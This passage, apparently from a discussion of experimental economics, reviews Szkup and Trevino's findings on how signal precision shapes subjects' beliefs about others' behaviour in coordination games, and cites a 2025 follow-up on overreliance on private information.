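The reported beliefs were nevertheless close, on average, to what subjects did within ranges of signals 10 units wide. These ranges are too wide to show how accurate beliefs were at the cutoff when the errors are about 1. But for most signals, subjects seem to have understood how others behaved, even though that behaviour differed from the equilibrium.

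Szkup and Trevino's model fits the cutoffs partly because it allows a different amount of optimism at each level of precision. The reported beliefs are better evidence because they don't depend on that fit, but they don't explain why precision should make people optimistic about others. A later experiment with a different game, in Szkup and Trevino's *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), also suggests that the difficulty lies in judging other people. Subjects relied too heavily on private information when their payoffs depended on someone else's choice, but not when they faced a similar decision alone.
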